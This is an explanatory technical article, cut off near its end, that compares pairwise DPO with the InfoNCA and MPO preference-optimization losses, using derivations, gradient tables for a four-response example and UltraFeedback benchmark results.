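# Multi-Preference and Group-Contrastive Preference Optimization Compared with Pairwise DPO

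## How pairwise DPO works and what it leaves unused

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Developers collect several responses to a prompt, such as a user's question, and have a person or another model score each one. Training then makes the high-scoring kind of response more likely and the low-scoring kind less likely.

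Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Because its loss takes only pairs, many developers with four or five responses per prompt keep two and drop the others. Several newer losses use all of the responses at once.

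### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and π(y|x) for the probability that a model π gives to y. Let μ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, and let r(x, y) be a reward, a number for how good the response is. DPO and the older procedure share one aim, which is to find the π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − α · KL(π ‖ μ)

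The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second penalizes drift from the reference model μ. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log μ(y|x) over responses drawn from π, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could start producing odd text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or produce only a handful of high-reward answers.

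This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to reach. Put both terms under one average, which gives E_π[r − α log(π/μ)]. Next, multiply μ(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/α) for every response and divide by the total Z(x), so that the results sum to one. Call this new distribution π*. The objective then equals −α · KL(π ‖ π*) + α log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are the same. So the best model is

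π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), or π*(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) · exp(r/α)

The optimum is therefore the reference model with probability shifted towards higher-reward responses. With α = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of a response's probability to its rival's by about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies it by about 148.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. To get around this, Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = α log(π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + α log Z(x). The term containing Z(x) is now the same for every response to a given prompt.

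The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, makes that term vanish. It takes the probability that one item beats another to be σ(difference in their strengths), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. Equal strengths give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. With rewards as the strengths, only the difference between two rewards matters, and α log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* and fits it to the observed choices by maximum likelihood. Define the implicit reward of a response as

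r_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x))

and the loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

−log σ(r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l))

In this derivation, β and α are the same quantity. Separate letters are useful because losses that use the scores scale them by α and scale the implicit reward by β. A common setting is β = 0.1, which gives an implicit reward of about 0.07 to a response that is twice as likely under the trained model as under the reference model.

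*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a fairly reassuring account of how much of this holds if human choices do not follow Bradley–Terry. The model fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources, given the prompt. When it does not fit, training still finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the real preferences, averaged over the pairs compared in the data. The strengths are fixed only up to an additive constant, since adding 5 to every one changes no prediction.

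It is very common in practice for a judge to score each response only once. The data then contain each pair in one order only, which amounts to a win probability of 100%. No finite gap between implicit rewards produces that probability, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum.

### UltraFeedback and the cut to pairs

Much of the research on DPO and its successors uses the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, wrote responses. GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four responses to a prompt at once, and separately wrote a critique with an overall rating. *Noise Contrastive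 Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same data for training, describes the scores as running from 0 to 10.

These scores are informative but far from perfect. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the response that humans preferred in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. When they used GPT-4's overall ratings instead, which it gave to one response at a time, accuracy on one of the four datasets fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. They suggest that the original ratings may have worked better because GPT-4 saw the four responses side by side, or because it rated four aspects of each response separately.

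DPO takes pairs, so somebody has to cut the fours down. Two conventions dominate.

The first, used by Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) in *Zephyr*, takes the response with the highest mean score as preferred and a random one of the remaining three as rejected. They chose a random response rather than the worst one to encourage diversity and make the task harder for the model. The published dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

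The second approach pairs the best response with the worst. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a small ranking model and kept the top and bottom ones. This is still common practice. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with a judge model and training on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) uses nearly the same recipe, with some extra conditions on which response can count as the best.

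Both conventions discard half of UltraFeedback, or about 128,000 responses that models had already written and GPT-4 had scored. The four responses to each prompt allow six comparisons, and each convention keeps one. Best-against-worst always drops the two middle-scoring responses, so the model never gets a direct comparison between a good answer and a mediocre one. Best-against-random includes middle-scoring responses for some prompts, but each prompt still yields only one comparison, sometimes between two nearly equal answers.

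Both also discard the size of the scores. A pair scored 9 and 2 produces the same loss as a pair scored 9 and 8.9. Some pipelines use the size as a filter. The CantoneseLLM developers, for example, kept a pair only if its two composite scores differed by at least 1.0. Once a pair passes the filter, its scores are not used again. Chen and colleagues criticize best-against-random for discarding both responses and scores, and Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, criticize best-against-worst for discarding responses.

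None of this is inherent in DPO. In their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues drew four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and built all six pairs from them. The theory doesn't favor either convention. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests the choice experimentally. It marks seven positions in the distribution of scores for a prompt, from the minimum to the maximum, and trains a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

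### Four responses and their gradients

For example, a prompt might have four responses, A, B, C and D, with scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2. Before the first training step, π_θ equals μ, so every log ratio and all four implicit rewards are zero.

Best-against-worst DPO compares A with D, so the loss is −log σ(r_θ(A) − r_θ(D)). Its derivative with respect to r_θ(A) is −(1 − σ(r_θ(A) − r_θ(D))). The gap between r_θ(A) and r_θ(D) is zero and σ(0) = 0.5, so this derivative is −0.5. The derivative with respect to r_θ(D) is +0.5. B and C do not appear in the loss, so their derivatives are zero.

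Training steps against the gradient to lower the loss, so a negative gradient raises the response's implicit reward and a positive one lowers it.

| Response | Score | Implicit reward at start | Gradient, best against worst | Average gradient, best against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 | +0.17 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.17 |
| D | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.17 |

The last column averages over the three possible draws of a rejected response. In any one draw, the rejected response gets the full +0.5 and the other two candidates get 0. On average, this convention pushes B, a fairly good answer, down as hard as D. Best-against-worst pairing leaves B out. Neither convention pushes B up, and neither would treat B differently if its score were 8.9 or 2.1.

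As training goes on, the two non-zero gradients shrink together. Once A leads D by 2 in implicit reward, they are −0.12 for A and +0.12 for D. If the model has the order wrong by 2, they are −0.88 and +0.88. Rafailov and colleagues consider this automatic weighting important because a simpler version of the loss without it could make the model's text degenerate. The gradients for B and C stay at zero. All four probabilities depend on the same network parameters, so a step on A and D also shifts B and C, but no term in the loss controls the direction of that shift.

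### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks recur in comparisons between these losses, and in all three a strong language model stands in for human judges.

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Judges of this kind favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked for detail. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. This adjustment narrowed the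 baseline's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, then compares them again with their order swapped.

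MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of these benchmarks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

MT-Bench does not distinguish well between models. Li and colleagues found that it could confidently separate only 22.6% of pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard and 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues applied DPO to an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 26.8%, while its MT-Bench score, graded by GPT-4, rose only from 7.5 to 7.6.

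Papers from 2023 and early 2024 often report the original AlpacaEval, whose baseline was the much weaker text-davinci-003, so the 90.6% that Tunstall and colleagues obtained there cannot be compared with an AlpacaEval 2 score. GPT-4 models also often both score the training data and judge the result. Chen and colleagues chose GPT-4-based benchmarks so that the test would match the scores they trained on. A gain under those conditions is good evidence that the model has learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly, but weaker evidence that people would prefer its responses.

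### Who wrote the responses

Off-policy data are responses that other models wrote, while on-policy data are sampled from the model being trained or from its starting checkpoint. UltraFeedback's responses are off-policy for nearly any model that trains on them. The original DPO recipe is closer to on-policy, since it samples both responses from the reference model.

Meng and colleagues built their experiments around this difference, and other researchers have reused the setups. In the "Base" setup, the model trained on UltraFeedback as published. In the "Instruct" setup, Meng and colleagues kept only the prompts and had the starting model write five new responses to each. They call this setup closer to on-policy rather than fully on-policy because the model wrote the responses only once, before training began.

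The source of the data can matter as much as the loss. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO and mixed in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model itself. The length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the preferred responses were poor, the same change raised the win rate by only 1.9 points. Comparing two losses is therefore not very informative unless both models were trained on the same responses.

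Pan and colleagues also tested which responses to pair, using five per prompt ranked by a reward model. Pairing the best with the worst gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%. Keeping the best response and replacing the worst with any of the three in between lowered the win rate slightly, to between 33.6% and 34.5%. Keeping the worst and using a lower-quality preferred response lowered it much more, to as little as 25.8%. They conclude that performance depends mostly on the preferred response, and they cite an earlier study by Khaki and colleagues (2024) in which best-against-worst and best-against-random pairs performed about equally well.

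This gives some reason to doubt that the discarded responses would be very useful. But every run in the experiment still used one pair per prompt, so it shows how much the choice of rejected response matters without directly testing what a model would gain from training on all the rejected responses together.

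## InfoNCA: matching the model to the scores of all responses

InfoNCA turns the scores of all the responses to a prompt into target probabilities and trains the model to match them. Chen and colleagues designed it for data like UltraFeedback, where every response has a score. Scores also take less work to collect than comparisons when there are many responses, since K responses need K scores but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair.

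### Picking out the best model's response

The derivation starts from a guessing task with a prompt x and K responses in random order. One response came from π*, the optimal model of the KL-penalized objective, and the other K − 1 came from the reference model μ. The task is to identify the response from π*, given the reward of each response.

Write ν for the position of the response from π*. The probability of seeing this particular set of responses is then

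π*(y_ν|x) · ∏_{i≠ν} μ(y_i|x) = [π*(y_ν|x)/μ(y_ν|x)] · ∏_i μ(y_i|x)

The product on the right runs over all K responses, so it has the same value whichever response is the right answer. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule leaves only the ratios:

p(ν) = [π*(y_ν|x)/μ(y_ν|x)] / Σ_j [π*(y_j|x)/μ(y_j|x)]

Since π* = μ · exp(r/α)/Z(x), each ratio equals exp(r/α)/Z(x). The Z(x) cancels, which gives

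p(ν) = exp(r(x, y_ν)/α) / Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j)/α)

This is a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The chance that a response came from the best model therefore depends only on the rewards. It doesn't matter how likely the reference model was to write it. (The paper's main text prints this formula without α, but the proof includes it.)

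If π_θ is proportional to μ · exp(r_θ), the earlier steps give the model's probabilities for the same question as a softmax of the implicit rewards r_θ. Training then moves these probabilities toward the correct ones.

One obstacle remains, which is that nobody can sample from π*. Chen and colleagues get around it with importance sampling. They draw all K responses from μ and weight the loss for each possible answer by π*/μ, or exp(r/α)/Z(x), so that the average comes out as if that response had come from π*. Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/α) over the reference model's responses, and they estimate it from the K responses at hand. The resulting loss is

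−Σ_i p_i^target · log p_i^model

where p^target is the softmax of r_i/α and p^model is the softmax of r_θ(x, y_i). This is a cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, with a probability for each class in place of a single correct label.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match. For that to happen in every set of responses, the differences between implicit rewards must equal the differences between scores divided by α, so

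r_θ(x, y) = r(x, y)/α + C(x)

C(x) can be any function of the prompt, because adding the same amount to every implicit reward leaves the softmax unchanged. Chen and colleagues write that the loss reaches 0 at this point, but that is true only when the target assigns all probability to one response. Otherwise, the minimum loss is the entropy of the target.

The theory assumes β = 1. In practice the implicit reward is β log(π_θ/μ), and substituting this into the optimum gives π_θ ∝ μ · exp(r/(αβ)). The KL penalty therefore has strength αβ, and lowering either α or β lets the model move further from the reference model.

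### The link to InfoNCE

InfoNCA is named after InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018 for learning representations from unlabeled data. InfoNCE mixes one real match, such as the true continuation of a recording, with random samples, and the model has to pick it out. Whoever builds the task knows the right answer, so the loss is −log of the probability the model gives it. In InfoNCA, nobody knows which response came from π*, and possibly none did, so the scores are used to give each response a probability of being the right one.

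Chen and colleagues consider this origin an advantage because the derivation needs no Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model of how people choose. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes what such a model would require, treating InfoNCE as the likelihood that one candidate wins a contest. The softmax is then correct if each candidate's appeal is its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. Other kinds of noise can require a different formula. InfoNCA's softmax comes from the exponential in π* instead, so it doesn't depend on Gumbel noise. It does require the scores to be the rewards in the KL-penalized objective, which is also a strong assumption.

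### What α controls

The temperature α sets how sharply the target favors the best response. These are the targets for the four responses with scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2:

| Response | Score | α = 0.01 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.676 | 0.438 |
| B | 7 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.249 | 0.293 |
| C | 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.161 |
| D | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.108 |

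As α approaches zero, the target puts everything on the top response and the sizes of the scores stop mattering. With only two responses, the loss then becomes

−log [exp(r_θ(y_w)) / (exp(r_θ(y_w)) + exp(r_θ(y_l)))] = −log σ(r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l))

which is exactly the DPO loss. With more than two responses it becomes a one-versus-k loss, with the best response preferred and all the others rejected.

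With two responses and α above zero, InfoNCA is a softer version of DPO. The target for the better response is σ((r_w − r_l)/α) instead of 1, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two implicit rewards, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. At α = 2, that gap is 3.5 for A and D, and 1 for A and B.

### The gradient on the four responses

The gradient has a very simple form. The log of the model's probability for response k is r_θ(y_k) minus the log of the softmax's denominator. Its derivative with respect to r_θ(y_i) is therefore 1 − p_i^model if k = i, and −p_i^model otherwise. Weighting these by the targets, adding them up and flipping the sign gives

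p_i^model · Σ_k p_k^target − p_i^target = p_i^model − p_i^target

because the targets sum to one. A response's implicit reward rises if the model gives it less than its target share, and falls if the model gives it more.

All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so each response has a share of 0.25. With α = 2 the starting gradients are:

| Response | Score | Target | Starting share | Gradient |
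|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.676 | 0.25 | −0.426 |
| B | 7 | 0.249 | 0.25 | +0.001 |
| C | 4 | 0.055 | 0.25 | +0.195 |
| D | 2 | 0.020 | 0.25 | +0.230 |

InfoNCA pushes both C and D down, and D harder. Best-against-worst DPO would leave C out, and best-against-random would push C and D down equally on average. B barely moves under InfoNCA, even though its score of 7 is well above the average of 5.5, because the first step raises a response only if its exp(r/α) is above the set's average exp(r/α), and A contributes most of that average. At α = 2, a response needs a score above 7.01 to be raised. This threshold rises to 8.3 at α = 0.5 and falls to 6.2 at α = 5, where B gets a small push upward.

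Although B starts slowly, its implicit reward would end up above where it began if the four implicit rewards could move freely. The four gradients always sum to zero, so the rewards would also keep a sum of zero, and they would settle at 1.75 for A, 0.75 for B, −0.75 for C and −1.75 for D. In a real model, all four probabilities depend on the same parameters, and training often stops long before this point, so the early gradients probably matter more than the final values.

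### What the derivation assumes

The guessing task assumes that every response except the one from π* came from the reference model μ. UltraFeedback breaks this assumption because its responses came from other models. If those models have a different distribution q, the correct posterior is proportional to μ · exp(r/α)/q, and InfoNCA omits the factor μ/q.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the solution r_θ = r/α + C(x) matches the targets in every possible set of responses, no matter who wrote them. A model with unlimited capacity and data would therefore still reach it. Real models have limited capacity and data, and they fit best where they have data, which here is text that the model being trained might rarely write itself. DPO has the same problem when it trains on UltraFeedback.

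The second approximation is estimating Z(x) from only K responses. Chen and colleagues say that a larger K makes the estimate more accurate and less biased. The estimate affects how much weight each set of responses gets, but not the targets within a set. Suppose the same prompt had a second set of responses with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. At α = 2, the exact objective would give the set with A, B, C and D about eight times as much weight, while the practical loss weights both sets equally. The overall level of the scores also has no effect on the practical loss, so a set with scores of 7, 5, 2 and 0 has the same targets as A, B, C and D.

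The assumption about the scores is harder to defend. InfoNCA treats the gap between 9 and 7 as equal to the gap between 4 and 2. At α = 2, either gap gives the higher-scored response 2.7 times the target share of the other, but GPT-4 may not use its scale so evenly. If a judge compressed the top of the scale, InfoNCA's targets would change, while DPO would be unaffected because the order of the responses would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues make the related criticism that relying on the size of the scores makes InfoNCA sensitive to noisy or poorly calibrated judges.

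In this example, an error of one point on GPT-4's ten-point scale can decide whether training pushes B up or down. If GPT-4 had given B an 8 instead of a 7, B's starting gradient would be −0.10, which clearly pushes it up. With a 6, the gradient would be +0.08, which pushes it down.

A very small α removes this dependence on the size of the gaps, but it also makes the target strongly favor the better response when the scores are nearly tied. At α = 0.01, a lead of just 0.1 points produces target odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the loss treats a near-tie almost the same as a gap of seven points.

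### Does InfoNCA reward poor responses?

*REFA* (2024), which proposes a loss without a reference model, argues that InfoNCA encourages low-rated responses. InfoNCA's loss is a sum with one term per response, and each term falls when the probability of that response rises. A response with a score of 2 still has a target above zero, so its term pushes its probability up.

This is correct for each term but misleading about the sum. At the start of the example, D's own term contributes −0.015 to D's gradient, and the other three terms, which have D in their denominators, contribute +0.245. The total is +0.230, so the model learns to make D less likely relative to the other responses.

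The total does push a poor response up in two situations. One is when the model's share for it has fallen below the target. If D's share dropped to 0.5%, the gradient would be −0.015 and the loss would push D back towards 2%. The other is when every response to the prompt is poor. With scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and α = 2, the response scored 3 has a target of 0.387 and a starting gradient of −0.137. DPO also pushes up the better of two bad responses, so only the push back towards a target is specific to InfoNCA.

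*REFA* also objects to the endpoint of training. When the two distributions match and β = 1, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the targets times the reference model's probabilities. The paper describes this as a distorted version of the targets and says the reference model could bias it permanently. Gupta and colleagues call this endpoint suboptimal and suggest matching the model's own log-probabilities to the scores instead.

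Multiplying the target by the reference model μ gives a distribution proportional to μ · exp(r/α), which is the exact solution of the objective that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback also start from. That objective deliberately keeps some probability on poor responses, because its KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping any response the reference model might generate. It is reasonable to want poor responses to disappear completely, especially when the reference model is weak, but that is a disagreement with the objective, which InfoNCA solves faithfully.

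In practice, D would keep much less probability than 2% suggests. Its target is a share of the softmax of implicit rewards, which are log ratios multiplied by β. The targets at α = 2 require a gap of 3.5 between the implicit rewards of A and D. With β = 0.1, D's probability relative to the reference model must be e^35 times smaller than A's, which is practically zero. With β = 0.01, Chen and colleagues' default, the log ratios would have to differ by 350, or more than one unit per token for 300-token responses. A single pass through the data is unlikely to produce a difference that large.

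Chen and colleagues also tested InfoNCA without the reference model, replacing β log(π_θ/μ) with β log π_θ and training on the same data. The MT-Bench score dropped to 4.65, well below the 6.45 of the model before preference training, and the average KL divergence per token rose from 0.47 to 4.39. Adding an SFT loss brought the score back to 7.15, which is still below ordinary InfoNCA. This suggests that removing the reference model from InfoNCA without other changes hurts performance, but it does not rule out every loss without a reference model. *REFA*, for example, divides log-probabilities by response length and makes other changes that this experiment lacked.

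### Results on UltraFeedback

Chen and colleagues started from the SFT version of Mistral-7B that Tunstall and colleagues used for Zephyr. They trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback using QLoRA, a memory-saving technique that updates a small set of added parameters. Their DPO baseline is the published Zephyr model. They also trained two other DPO versions, one on three pairs per prompt, presumably the top response against each of the others, and one on all six.

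| Training | MT-Bench | Original AlpacaEval (%) | Wins against one-pair DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 | 85.20 | not reported |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, four responses | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |

InfoNCA scores highest of these methods on both benchmarks, beating DPO by 0.29 points on MT-Bench and 1.75 percentage points on AlpacaEval. The DPO model in this comparison is the published Zephyr model, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. However, an earlier version of the paper includes a DPO model trained with Chen and colleagues' own code, which scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.66% on AlpacaEval. This narrows InfoNCA's leads only slightly. InfoNCA also stayed slightly closer to the starting model than DPO did, with a KL divergence per token of 0.47 against 0.53.

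These gains are small for such noisy benchmarks. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the original AlpacaEval does not correct for answer length. The lead is also smaller against better baselines. IPO, another pairwise loss, reached 7.45 on MT-Bench, and KTO, which learns from responses labeled as good or bad, reached 91.93% on AlpacaEval.

In the direct comparison with one-pair DPO, DPO on three pairs scored 58.1%, slightly above InfoNCA's 56.9%. The difference is probably noise. The paper shows a rating screen with an MT-Bench question and a separate verdict for each turn, and with 160 such verdicts the standard error would be about 4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that InfoNCA outperforms preference-based methods by making full use of the data, but the three-pair result weakens the case that the extra responses need a new loss. DPO on all six pairs did no better than DPO on one, so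 using every comparison doesn't automatically help.

InfoNCA and three-pair DPO should behave similarly, because the default α in these experiments is 0.01, which Chen and colleagues treat as practically zero. At that setting, the scores only determine which response is best, apart from ties, and the starting gradients in the example are −0.75 for A and +0.25 for each of the others. DPO on A against B, C and D gives −1.5 and +0.5, which is the same direction at twice the size. The two methods also stay close later in training. If the implicit rewards were 2, 1, 0 and −1, B would receive 67% of the total downward push under InfoNCA and 62% under three-pair DPO.

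If the reported model used the default, its gains come mostly from having three rejected responses instead of one, and are weak evidence about the value of score sizes. Chen and colleagues' hyperparameter search also supports this. With β fixed at 0.01, changing α from 0.01 to 3.33 kept the MT-Bench score between 6.86 and 7.40, with no clear trend. With α fixed at 0.01, changing β moved it between 5.16 and 7.40. They suggest that GPT-4's scores in the training data may be too noisy to help, or may rate different qualities from those the benchmarks reward.

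The number of responses had a more consistent effect. The average score rose from 81.9 with two responses per prompt to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. This score averages MT-Bench, multiplied by ten, with AlpacaEval, and covers both InfoNCA and its companion loss NCA. For InfoNCA alone, the average rose from 82.2 with two responses to 84.3 with four.

In the earlier version of the paper, four responses generally gave a better trade-off between benchmark scores and drift from the starting model across many settings of α and β, but the best results with two responses were about as good as the best with four. The extra responses may therefore make good performance easier to reach without improving the best achievable result. The same experiments also produced InfoNCA models that repeated themselves and scored very badly on MT-Bench, although small changes to settings such as the learning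 rate could fix this.

### Later work

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) also trains on a softmax target distribution over all responses and treats pairwise DPO as the special case in which one response in a pair gets all the weight. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method averaged 46.2% accuracy across six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for DPO. The method also combines several dimensions of preference, so the gain might not come from the target distribution. The benchmarks are also multiple-choice style tests, so they don't measure how well a model answers open-ended requests.

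*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It chooses weights over a group of sampled responses to maximize average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the model's current distribution over the group. The solution is a softmax of R/τ + s, where R is a response's reward, τ plays the role of α, and the softmax of s gives the current distribution. This has the same form as π*, with the current model in place of a frozen reference model. Sampling from the model during training also removes the mismatch that InfoNCA has on UltraFeedback.

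Two other recent papers, *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) on mathematical reasoning and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), use NCA instead. Both work with pairs of responses, where InfoNCA with a small α would be DPO. Gupta and colleagues retested InfoNCA using all four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and it scored lower than pairwise DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

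## Group-contrastive losses: a preferred set against a rejected set

Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), which Gupta and colleagues first published as SWEPO, uses scores only to sort the responses to a prompt into two sets. Responses that score above the prompt's average go into the preferred set, and the rest go into the rejected set. A single loss then compares the two sets, much as DPO compares two responses. Score differences within a set have no effect, so the judge's scores can be less precise than those InfoNCA needs.

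### The loss and its special cases

Imagine drawing one of the K responses at random, with each response's chance proportional to exp(r_θ). This is the same softmax that InfoNCA fits to its targets. Write W₊ for the sum of exp(r_θ) over the preferred set and W₋ for the sum over the rejected set. The chance that the draw lands in the preferred set is

P = W₊ / (W₊ + W₋)

and the MPO loss is −log P. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by W₊ gives an equivalent form:

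−log σ(log W₊ − log W₋)

This is the DPO loss, with log W₊ and log W₋ in place of the implicit rewards of two responses. The log of a sum of exponentials is a soft maximum. For implicit rewards of 3 and 0 it is 3.05, so the higher reward almost entirely determines the result. *DGPO* (2026) combines the responses in each group in the same way, after adjusting each one by a learned measure of confidence.

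With one response in each set, the loss is exactly DPO. With one preferred response y_w and k rejected ones, it becomes the one-versus-k loss:

log(1 + Σ_l exp(r_θ(y_l) − r_θ(y_w)))

InfoNCA gives the same loss in the limit as α approaches zero. Yuxin Chen, Junfei Tan and others proposed this loss for recommender systems in 2024 under the name softmax DPO (S-DPO), for cases where a user chose one item and passed over several.

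The one-versus-k loss differs from a sum of DPO losses because its comparisons share the preferred response and so are not independent. When all four implicit rewards are equal, the preferred response has a 1/4 chance of beating all three others, but multiplying the three pairwise chances of 1/2 gives 1/8. A response that has beaten two rivals is probably strong and will probably beat the third. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of one correct and two incorrect responses, where the joint chance is 1/3 and the product is 1/4.

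### The gradient on the four responses

The gradient on a response's implicit reward is

−(1 − P) · exp(r_θ(y_i)) / W₊ for a preferred response
+(1 − P) · exp(r_θ(y_i)) / W₋ for a rejected one

The preferred set therefore gets a total upward push of 1 − P, and the rejected set an equal downward push. As in DPO, the push shrinks as the model gets the comparison right. Within each set, each response's share of the push is proportional to its exp(r_θ).

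The mean score of A, B, C and D is 5.5, so A and B are preferred and C and D are rejected. At the start of training P is 0.5, and the gradients are:

| Response | Score | Set | MPO | One-versus-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | preferred | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| B | 7 | preferred | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| C | 4 | rejected | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| D | 2 | rejected | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The losses differ mainly in how they treat B. Pairwise DPO either leaves B out or pushes it down. The one-versus-k loss pushes B down as hard as it pushes down D, while InfoNCA at α = 2 leaves B almost where it was. MPO pushes B up as hard as it pushes up A. Gupta and colleagues argue that treating high-scoring responses as negatives distorts learning. This concern is reasonable when the second-best answer is good.

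MPO is also less sensitive to small scoring errors in this example. Giving B a 6 or an 8 instead of a 7 leaves all four gradients unchanged, whereas under InfoNCA that change determined whether B went up or down. MPO is instead sensitive to errors that move a response from one set to the other. With the other three scores fixed, B stays in the preferred set as long as it scores above 5. At 5 it equals the new mean and joins the rejected set, so its gradient jumps from −0.25 to +0.25 and A's goes from −0.25 to −0.75.

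Using the mean as the boundary has some odd effects. Four excellent responses with scores of 9.5, 9.2, 8.8 and 8.5 produce the same gradients as the example, so training pushes the 8.8 response down as hard as C. The size of the push also depends on how many responses fall on each side of the mean. One preferred response against three rejected ones gives a total push of 0.75 in each direction at the start, while three preferred against one rejected gives 0.25. If all the scores are equal, no response is above the mean, so training skips the prompt.

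### How each set shares its push

The loss divides the upward push among the preferred responses in proportion to exp(r_θ), so the one already ahead gets the most. If A leads B by 1 in implicit reward, A gets 73% of the push, and if it leads by 2, it gets 88%. The same rule is more useful on the rejected side, where the response that still has the highest implicit reward gets the strongest downward push.

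If the implicit rewards could move freely in very small steps, the difference between exp(−r_θ(A)) and exp(−r_θ(B)) would stay constant during training. If A's reward started at 0.1 and B's at 0, A's would rise without limit while B's would level off at about 2.35, so a small initial difference would determine which preferred response's reward keeps rising.

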